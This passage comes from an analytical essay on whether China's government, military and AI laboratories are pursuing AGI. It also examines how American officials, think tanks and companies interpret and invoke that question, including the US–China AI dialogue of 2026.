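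Johnson could have made a better case for his reading of that session by citing the professor who briefed the Politburo, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zheng understands AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. Xi has therefore listened to someone who takes AGI seriously, but this doesn't show that he agrees, just as his merit citation for Hu Xiaofeng doesn't.

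The local documents mostly use 通用人工智能 as a fashionable name for large models. More than 300 teams entered the Anhui contest in 2023, when no AGI existed, and the province offered subsidies to winning projects that settled there. Chan's essay *Does China care about AGI?* similarly argues that AI and AGI seem almost interchangeable in the Beijing measures. This is true of the sections on shared computing, open datasets and uses in medicine and finance. It is less convincing for the line about exploring "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through embodied and brain-inspired systems, because companies in the city already had general-purpose models by then and had little need for a new path to them.

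Johnson most clearly misreads the meeting at the industry ministry. Officials there asked for "general large models and industry-specific large models", where "general" means usable across many industries, as opposed to built for one, such as steelmaking. Johnson concludes from the meeting that AGI had become a core part of national industrial strategy. The Beijing institute does work on AGI, with backing from the Ministry of Science and Technology. That backing shows that the Chinese state funds some AGI research, but not that AGI is central to its strategy.

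Better evidence for Johnson's view appeared five months after his article, in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan calls for the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Qian quotes, and its next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific ones. Qian argues that because the drafters used separate terms, 通用人工智能 can no longer be explained away as just meaning general-purpose AI. The line also resembles the Beijing measures of 2023, which fits Johnson's claim that the central government takes up ideas that cities have tried first.

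However, "explore" is a weak verb in a Chinese plan, and AGI does not appear in the plan's summary. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is close and will change everything.

### The CNAS study

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. Stokes considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He thinks none is enough alone and calls China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley and may never do so. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian report on the study, Stokes also thinks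 AGI is not a formally defined national goal.

This view fits the documents better than Chan's flat denial or Johnson's description of AGI as "central". The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI and one institute has AGI in its name, but the AI Plus plan's targets are all about using AI.

Stokes also doubts that the first country to have AGI would automatically dominate. It would still have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and in some cases this might not work. If he is right, a country that already used AI in its factories and armed forces would be better placed to use AGI, even if another country had invented it. AI Plus would then be useful preparation for AGI whether or not its drafters had AGI in mind. This part of the study is informed speculation, as Stokes acknowledges, because he assumes that AGI exists or soon will.

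He also suggests that a hidden Chinese programme could be hard to identify, because civilian companies need the same chips, electricity and engineers. American analysts might see a very large data centre and still not know whether it was training an AGI or serving a shopping app.

### What the laboratories say they want

Several of China's leading AI companies are much more direct than the government about pursuing AGI. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He used the English abbreviations, so the terms do not depend on translation. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the same year that his company was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (learning from images and sound as well as text).

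Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (now called Z.ai), described a different design in an interview that Qian quotes. His company would first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet so that it could learn by repeatedly acting and observing the results. Zhipu grew out of the Tsinghua University group behind ChatGLM2, the model PLA researchers used to try to improve military news writing, so its ambitions are of some interest to the armed forces. But Zhang gave the interview shortly before the company went public, when he had good reason to sound ambitious.

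Some scientists at state institutions, who have less commercial reason to promote AGI, hold similar views. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AGI to arrive in three steps, as AI learns from people, then from virtual worlds and finally from the physical world. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-linked laboratory, predicted that in 2026 "world models", which forecast how surroundings will respond to an action, would become the main route to AGI. The RAND researchers who surveyed PLA journals thought that tactical decisions might require something similar.

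Other prominent people in China disagree. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China should apply AI to practical development problems, and he leaves AGI to the Americans. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, thinks delivering AI to everyone is more important than pursuing AGI. Many Chinese researchers on AI governance think only DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, is really pursuing AGI. The policy journal American Affairs suggests the most influential view in China may be that AI is something like electricity.

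China's investment in robots is the hardest evidence to interpret. In the CSET study *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) interpret it as a path to AGI. Another CSET analysis argues that China is pursuing AI adoption and AGI at the same time, by several technical routes. Qian agrees that many scientists see robots as a path to AGI, but she thinks officials probably have the low birth rate and shrinking workforce in mind. A city that pays people to guide robots through household chores, recording every movement, serves both AGI research and the need for labor. State laboratories encourage this overlap by presenting their AGI research as part of AI Plus.

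Whether Chinese robotics work aims at AGI matters less to the PLA than to people who study Chinese policy. Robots, sensors and data on how machines move are already useful for drones and unmanned vehicles. Even if robotics does not lead to AGI, the PLA will have better specialized systems to choose from.

Chinese laboratories may do work relevant to AGI without using the term, so searching Chinese texts for "AGI" can miss it. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its AI system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days, and that the institute fed records of the system's work back into training. American laboratories would call this an early form of recursive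 self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and many of their researchers expect it to lead to AGI. Neither Chinese organization used the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Both were reporting on themselves, and automated coding saves money whatever a company's long-term aims are.

### The shortage of computing power

Chinese laboratories that do want AGI have much less computing power than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified, the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. That average is about nine times Alibaba's yearly rate, though the companies may not count the same things as AI spending. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. Some of the laboratories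 kept the gap that small partly by training on American models' answers.

China is trying to make up the difference with its own chips. Chinese chips had 41 per cent of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia had at least 90 per cent before 2023. But the United States and its allies keep China from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one.

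Chan points out that if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Beijing would therefore have a reason to emphasize adoption and robots even if its leaders privately thought AGI mattered more. Qian suspects something similar among the scientists. A theory in which AGI comes from contact with the physical world makes chips less important and Chinese factories more important, so it appeals to people who are short of chips. She thinks necessity, policy and real conviction have probably developed together.

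China's present policy is therefore only partial evidence of what its leaders believe, because it also reflects their limited supply of advanced chips. If Chinese factories learn to make those chips in large numbers, the leaders could decide to race to AGI, though Qian expects they still would not copy the American route.

### Official language in late 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Party and the State Council issued 19 measures on advanced technology. According to Business Standard's *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the measures call for breakthroughs in AI theory, the full rollout of AI Plus, and monitoring that keeps AI "safe, reliable and controllable". They warn officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and threaten to punish those whose blind investments cause major losses. The Reuters report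 mentions no AGI goal. Johnson could cite the call for "original and disruptive" innovation, but a leadership that wanted AGI whatever the cost would probably not make officials afraid to fund it.

Talks with the United States have added a confusion over English terms. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that the Trump administration now says "superintelligence", or SI, where most people say AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was using his government's ordinary word for AI when he spoke on 10 November of a "superintelligence" dialogue with China, as bdnews24 reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An American statement that Xi has discussed superintelligence is therefore no evidence that Xi expects machines to surpass people.

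The Chinese side uses plainer language. Its foreign ministry calls the talks a China–US AI dialogue, according to 張 (2026), in *王毅：中美作為AI第一梯隊國家 有能力發展和管控AI*, and a social media account of the state broadcaster suggested that the November round could cover standards for grading risks. Foreign minister Wang Yi also spoke only of AI when he said on 23 October that the two countries should make sure it stays under human control, according to the English version in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

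Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent later told CNBC that the two had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with SI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this. The only public evidence in that account is an American official's recollection. "Involved" is also vague and, like *PLA Daily*'s "humans plan and AI executes", could allow weapons that fire on their own.

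## How Washington reads Chinese military writing on AI

Most American officials encounter Chinese military writing secondhand, in English. A translator or think-tank analyst selects an article or a tender, an expert testifies about it in Congress, and government bodies include it in assessments that lawmakers cite when they fund a programme or restrict an export. Everyone who handles the text shortens and rewords it, so a claim about "intelligentized" or "general-purpose" systems can unintentionally become a claim about AGI.

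### How Chinese texts reach Congress

PLA units published tenders requesting Nvidia chips, and McFaul and Bresnick described them in English in April 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* drew on that work in November, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security. The report also cited 2026 PLA exercises in which AI recognized targets and distributed fire, and drone swarms that China had displayed.

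Press coverage kept the kind of AI the same but lost some of the caveats. The commission wrote that Beijing wants the chips that "underpin its intelligentization drive", in a sentence that the Greek newspaper Ta Nea quotes in English. By intelligentized warfare, the commission meant AI in command, targeting, logistics and weapons. The tenders can't show how many American chips the PLA uses, but Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, concluded that China's high-end military computing still depends heavily on American technology. Newtalk did report one actual purchase, of H200 chips by Northwestern Polytechnical University.

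The link to policy is looser. The Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres on 16 November, two days before the commission published its report, so the report can't have prompted it. Operators abroad must now identify who uses their machines, and exporters need more licences for shipments to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) connects the rule to complaints from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress that Commerce was doing too little about smuggled chips. Chinese military documents gave officials a reason for the rule, but an argument inside the administration probably decided its timing.

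*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, is the PLA text that deals most directly with AGI, but it got little attention outside China. Its translator found one brief notice of it in an American newsletter in March 2025 and a faulty partial translation on a blog ten months later. The article therefore can't explain why American policymakers worried about Chinese AGI in 2024 or 2025.

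A civilian document, the State Council's 2017 AI plan, did far more to shape American views. It set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says it comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI. The plan set no deadline for AGI, though its 2030 date is easy to read as the finish line of a race. A country could lead the world in AI by selling more of it or using it better.

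References to AGI can enter American accounts of Chinese policy when a translator chooses an English equivalent for 通用人工智能. Suppose a city offers subsidies for 通用人工智能 and means chatbots. A translator writes "AGI", an analyst counts the subsidies as evidence of an AGI strategy, and a witness tells Congress that Chinese cities are funding AGI. The analyst and the witness each represent their source accurately. Johnson's case relied on several documents of this kind. The word "intelligentized" doesn't have the same translation problem, and American official writing on the PLA has mostly kept it.

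Americans also brought AGI into the discussion themselves. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Altman made the claim in the same year that Beijing published its AI plan, so it didn't have to come from a mistranslated Chinese text.

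### What American official bodies have claimed

In November 2024 the commission's top recommendation, out of 32, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

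The recommendation describes what the United States should build and cites no Chinese programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters at the time that China was racing towards AGI. The commission made its recommendation before Rong and Hu's article and the AI Plus plan appeared, and 16 months before a Chinese Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI. It could cite the 2017 plan, an institute in Beijing and the ambitions of a few companies, which is weak support for a project on that scale.

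In 2025 the commission shifted its emphasis from AI to quantum technology, calling for a large quantum initiative. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its claim about whoever leads in "quantum (and artificial intelligence)". In the same 2025 report, the commission asked the Commerce Department to investigate the dumping of Chinese robots and to widen export controls on autonomous technology, according to *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

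*Two Loops* (March 2026), a working paper by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, includes the commission's 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key terms. Its argument, however, is about how Chinese companies use AI in factories, collect data from production and improve their systems with that data. The staff warns that controls on training chips might not stop this, since openly published models need less computing power to use. None of the ten chapter titles in the commission's 2026 annual report mentions AGI, and the two on technology deal with data and with control of the whole "AI stack", from chips to models.

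The US intelligence agencies limited their assessment to existing technology. In 2025 they judged that the PLA "likely planned" to use large language models to produce fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. That matches what PLA authors had written about influence operations. The agencies may also have had secret evidence, though the word "likely" indicates that they weren't certain.

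Congress also requires the Pentagon to report every year on the Chinese military. In the roughly 100-page December 2025 edition, the Pentagon called the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable", according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The report's central claim about AI, reproduced in California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, is that China believes the next revolution in military affairs will come when armed forces adopt "intelligentized" warfare and fully integrate AI, big data, advanced computing and other technologies.

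Washington's description is a fair paraphrase of PLA theory, and it names a group of technologies, as the 2019 white paper did. But the phrase "China believes" makes one side of a debate sound like the state's settled view. PLA authors disagree on whether intelligentized war is a revolution or a later phase of informatized war, and the strategic guidelines were more cautious than the textbooks.

Politics can also affect what an official report leaves out. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon described the PLA as reliant on American AI chips but did not discuss President Trump's recent decision to sell high-end Nvidia chips to China. FDD called this an apparent dissonance in American policy.

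The House Select Committee on China held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" on 16 April 2026. Chan testified that Beijing was not pursuing AGI, though he took Chinese competition seriously. His testimony is compatible with the hearing's title, since a country can copy American models for use in factories.

A joint House report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), followed on 20 November. It concerns cheap Chinese models that anyone can download and that American companies already use widely. The committee chairmen called the models "good enough" and compared them to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. An annex covers Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Zhipu's chief executive says he wants AGI, but the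 chairmen worried mainly about dependence on Chinese software.

| Body and date | AI at issue | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2024 | AGI, for the United States to acquire | No Chinese programme in the recommendation |
| Intelligence agencies, 2025 | Large language models | Unpublished intelligence |
| Pentagon, December 2025 | AI across an "intelligentized" force | PLA doctrine |
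| Commission staff, March 2026 | Open models and industrial data | China's manufacturing and model releases |
| Select Committee hearing, April 2026 | Copied models; Chan denied an AGI goal | Expert testimony |
| Commission, November 2026 | "Intelligentization" and its chips | Tenders and exercises |
| House committees, November 2026 | "Good enough" open models | A committee investigation, partly classified |

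Official assessments of the PLA describe specialized systems and general-purpose models. The commission mentions AGI in its advice on what the United States should do.

### The case that China is racing to AGI

People who believe in an AGI race usually combine a claim about technology with one about China. Transformer lists the three parts of the technical claim by their American names: "short timelines" (AGI is near), a "fast takeoff" (it will arrive suddenly) and a "decisive strategic advantage" (a lead so large that rivals can never recover). If all of this is true, even modest evidence of a Chinese effort is alarming, because the United States might not get another chance.

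Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued along these lines for tighter chip controls. In 2024 he described an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and called for a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and power supply. His argument could hold even if China is not racing yet.

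By late 2026, the idea of recursive self-improvement had strengthened the technical claim. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, puts this idea at the center of the debate on export controls. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a small lead can grow on its own. The size of that lead would depend partly on how many chips each side has to run its automated researchers, so chip controls would matter even more.

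This position leads naturally to denying China chips and to a state programme like the one the commission wanted. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If both used their chips equally well, a model that takes an American laboratory three months to train would take a Chinese one between 30 months and 25 years. Distillation and better algorithms shorten these times a good deal, but chip controls still clearly hurt a country that wants to train the largest models first. They do far less harm to a PLA unit that only wants to run a finished model.

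Critics reply that Beijing doesn't behave like a government in such a race. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's remark on 20 November that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. He had reason to say so, since low orders make the licences look harmless, but low orders also fit Beijing's earlier limits on imports.

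Some newer evidence points the other way. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's research list describes proposed Chinese rules that would restrict exports of frontier AI models, which the commission also covered in its bulletin of 10 November 2026. The proposal suggests that the Chinese government considers these models valuable. But the government might be protecting commercial secrets or seeking something to bargain with, so the proposal is weak evidence of its views on AGI in particular.

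### The case that adequate systems in large numbers are the danger

Others in Washington worry more about what China can build and field with AI that already exists. The commission's March 2026 paper raises this concern about industry, and the House chairmen raise it about software. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that China, as the assembly hub for machines that use AI, could make the United States and other large markets depend on it. For the armed forces, the equivalent would be thousands of drones with good enough software, built by factories that can replace losses faster than American factories can.

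On this view, the United States would need more drones and munitions, and faster purchasing. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, explicitly to counter China's advantage in numbers. The House committees want an American alternative to Chinese open models, better knowledge of which models American organizations run, and penalties for extracting the abilities of American models. Controls on training chips would still help, but they couldn't be the centre of the strategy.

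Sceptics answer that the PLA may not be able to use what China makes. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a postdoctoral fellow at Tsinghua University, told Military Times that official China takes a "cautious" posture and that Chinese academics admit in open literature that the country can't currently close the overall gap in military AI. She said the PLA lacks the operational data that American forces have gathered over decades, and that it commands centrally, while AI works best with decentralized decisions. PLA authors freely admit the lack of data, and Sheng and his colleagues propose "micro-decision centres" to address the problem of centralized command.

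The same article quotes a 17 March 2026 study from the Modern War Institute at West Point, which describes the US lead as "commanding", partly because the United States has more than 4,000 data centres and China has about 400. Those counts are weak evidence because data centres range from a room of servers to a site that uses as much power as a city. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan thinks the PLA already leads in drone swarms, citing its drone carriers. The carriers show that the PLA can transport many drones, but the quality of a swarm depends mostly on software that outsiders haven't seen tested in combat.

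Numbers also matter less if the first position is right. A force with 10,000 adequate drones could lose to one whose AI found a flaw in the drones' software overnight. People who fear mass fielding have to assume that no such AI will arrive before the war they are preparing for. Many defence planners will accept that assumption because a war over Taiwan could come in the next few years.

### The case that the race story serves firms

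*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published in June 2025 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, is the best-known case against the claim that the United States and China are racing to AGI. According to the translator of Rong and Hu, it found little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top and argued that the race story served Western companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, extended the argument later that year in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is near and consider current methods promising but probably not enough to reach it. They see a real race to AGI among American companies.

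Transformer's article, whose author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a longer paper, describes how companies and investors have invoked China to win policies that benefit them. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules.

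The Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and the data-labelling company Scale AI were lobbying on the Chinese threat and winning contracts. The lobbying may have contributed, but the release of ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine also gave the Pentagon reasons to spend more in those years.

Companies also use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must win and should therefore withhold chips from China. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology abroad, which it calls "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser when DeepSeek's R1 appeared, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Both the Biden and Trump administrations spoke of a race with China,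 but Biden's mostly meant a race to reach AGI, while Trump's meant a race to get the world to use American technology.

Amodei might benefit from policies against Chinese AGI, but that wouldn't make his claims false or his fear insincere. Transformer is in an awkward position too because, as it discloses, its main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, two organizations that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. The strongest reply to the article is that Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged he had no view into China's defence sector, and that the Five-Year Plan's line on AGI came after his paper. Transformer discusses that line and calls it cautious. It also argues that any serious state effort to build AGI would have to centralize computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. Centralization is a good test, though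 Beijing could avoid it through an arrangement with one large company.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want Washington to talk to Beijing about AI risks and to stop assuming that domestic regulation helps China. They regret that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a possible partner. Critics might answer that Beijing can gain from talks while it catches up. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more that talk of a race will be self-fulfilling, because an American AGI project would give Chinese officials a reason to start their own.

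There is a little evidence for this effect. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant there said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark can't show how Beijing makes decisions, but it suggests how American language might strengthen opponents of safety rules in China.

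### What PLA writers make of American AI

PLA writers read American practice as selectively as Americans read PLA writing. In an April 2026 commentary, a *PLA Daily* contributor treated the campaign against Iran as proof of what AI can do in war. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that the contributor called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare, said that war had reached a "turning point", and thought rapid change inevitable. The contributor's recommendations were much narrower and focused on better battlefield awareness, including "active early warning" that tracks targets in real time, issues alerts and predicts what an enemy intends.

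American AI that was already in use therefore strengthened a Chinese argument for faster adoption. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Military Times that he saw no reason why the PLA would not copy the American and Israeli use of AI to identify targets and plan missions. The Chinese commentary may still have exaggerated American success, since an officer who wants funding for Chinese AI benefits from an impressive American example, much as American contractors benefit from an impressive Chinese one.

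When PLA writers discuss ethics, they describe the same American abilities as reckless. The PLA social media account that warned of "Pandora's box" was reacting to Google's decision in February 2025 to remove from its principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. China's arms makers were selling AI-enabled strike systems at the time. The criticism is useful to Beijing because it presents the United States as the country lowering the barriers to AI weapons, without restricting the PLA. It is still some evidence that PLA writers follow American companies' policies closely and expect general-purpose models from firms like Google to end up in American weapons.

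### The dialogue of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected them to begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Chinese statements kept using "artificial intelligence".

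American documents also use ambiguous AI terms. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) links to the November chip rule's press release, which has "American super intelligence" in its title. The rule covers rented access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies might use for a shopping app or a frontier model. A Chinese analyst who translated the title literally could conclude that Washington already has a superintelligence and is guarding it. This would be similar to an American reader misreading 通用人工智能 as AGI, though the ambiguity in the press release is deliberate.

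Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. Earlier in the year he had posted that the real threat to AI safety was any country other than the United States setting the global standard. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department announced its chip rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

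Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

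The most specific result is the unwritten understanding that people must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent's wording rules out autonomy only for "major military actions", and the word "major" could exclude many actions. A president who orders a blockade would satisfy this rule even if software then chose every ship to stop and every missile battery to strike.

The understanding would matter more if the two governments listed which decisions humans must make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without such limits, commanders could start relying on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. The incident channel might give officials some practice with smaller errors if each government is willing to admit them to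 the other.
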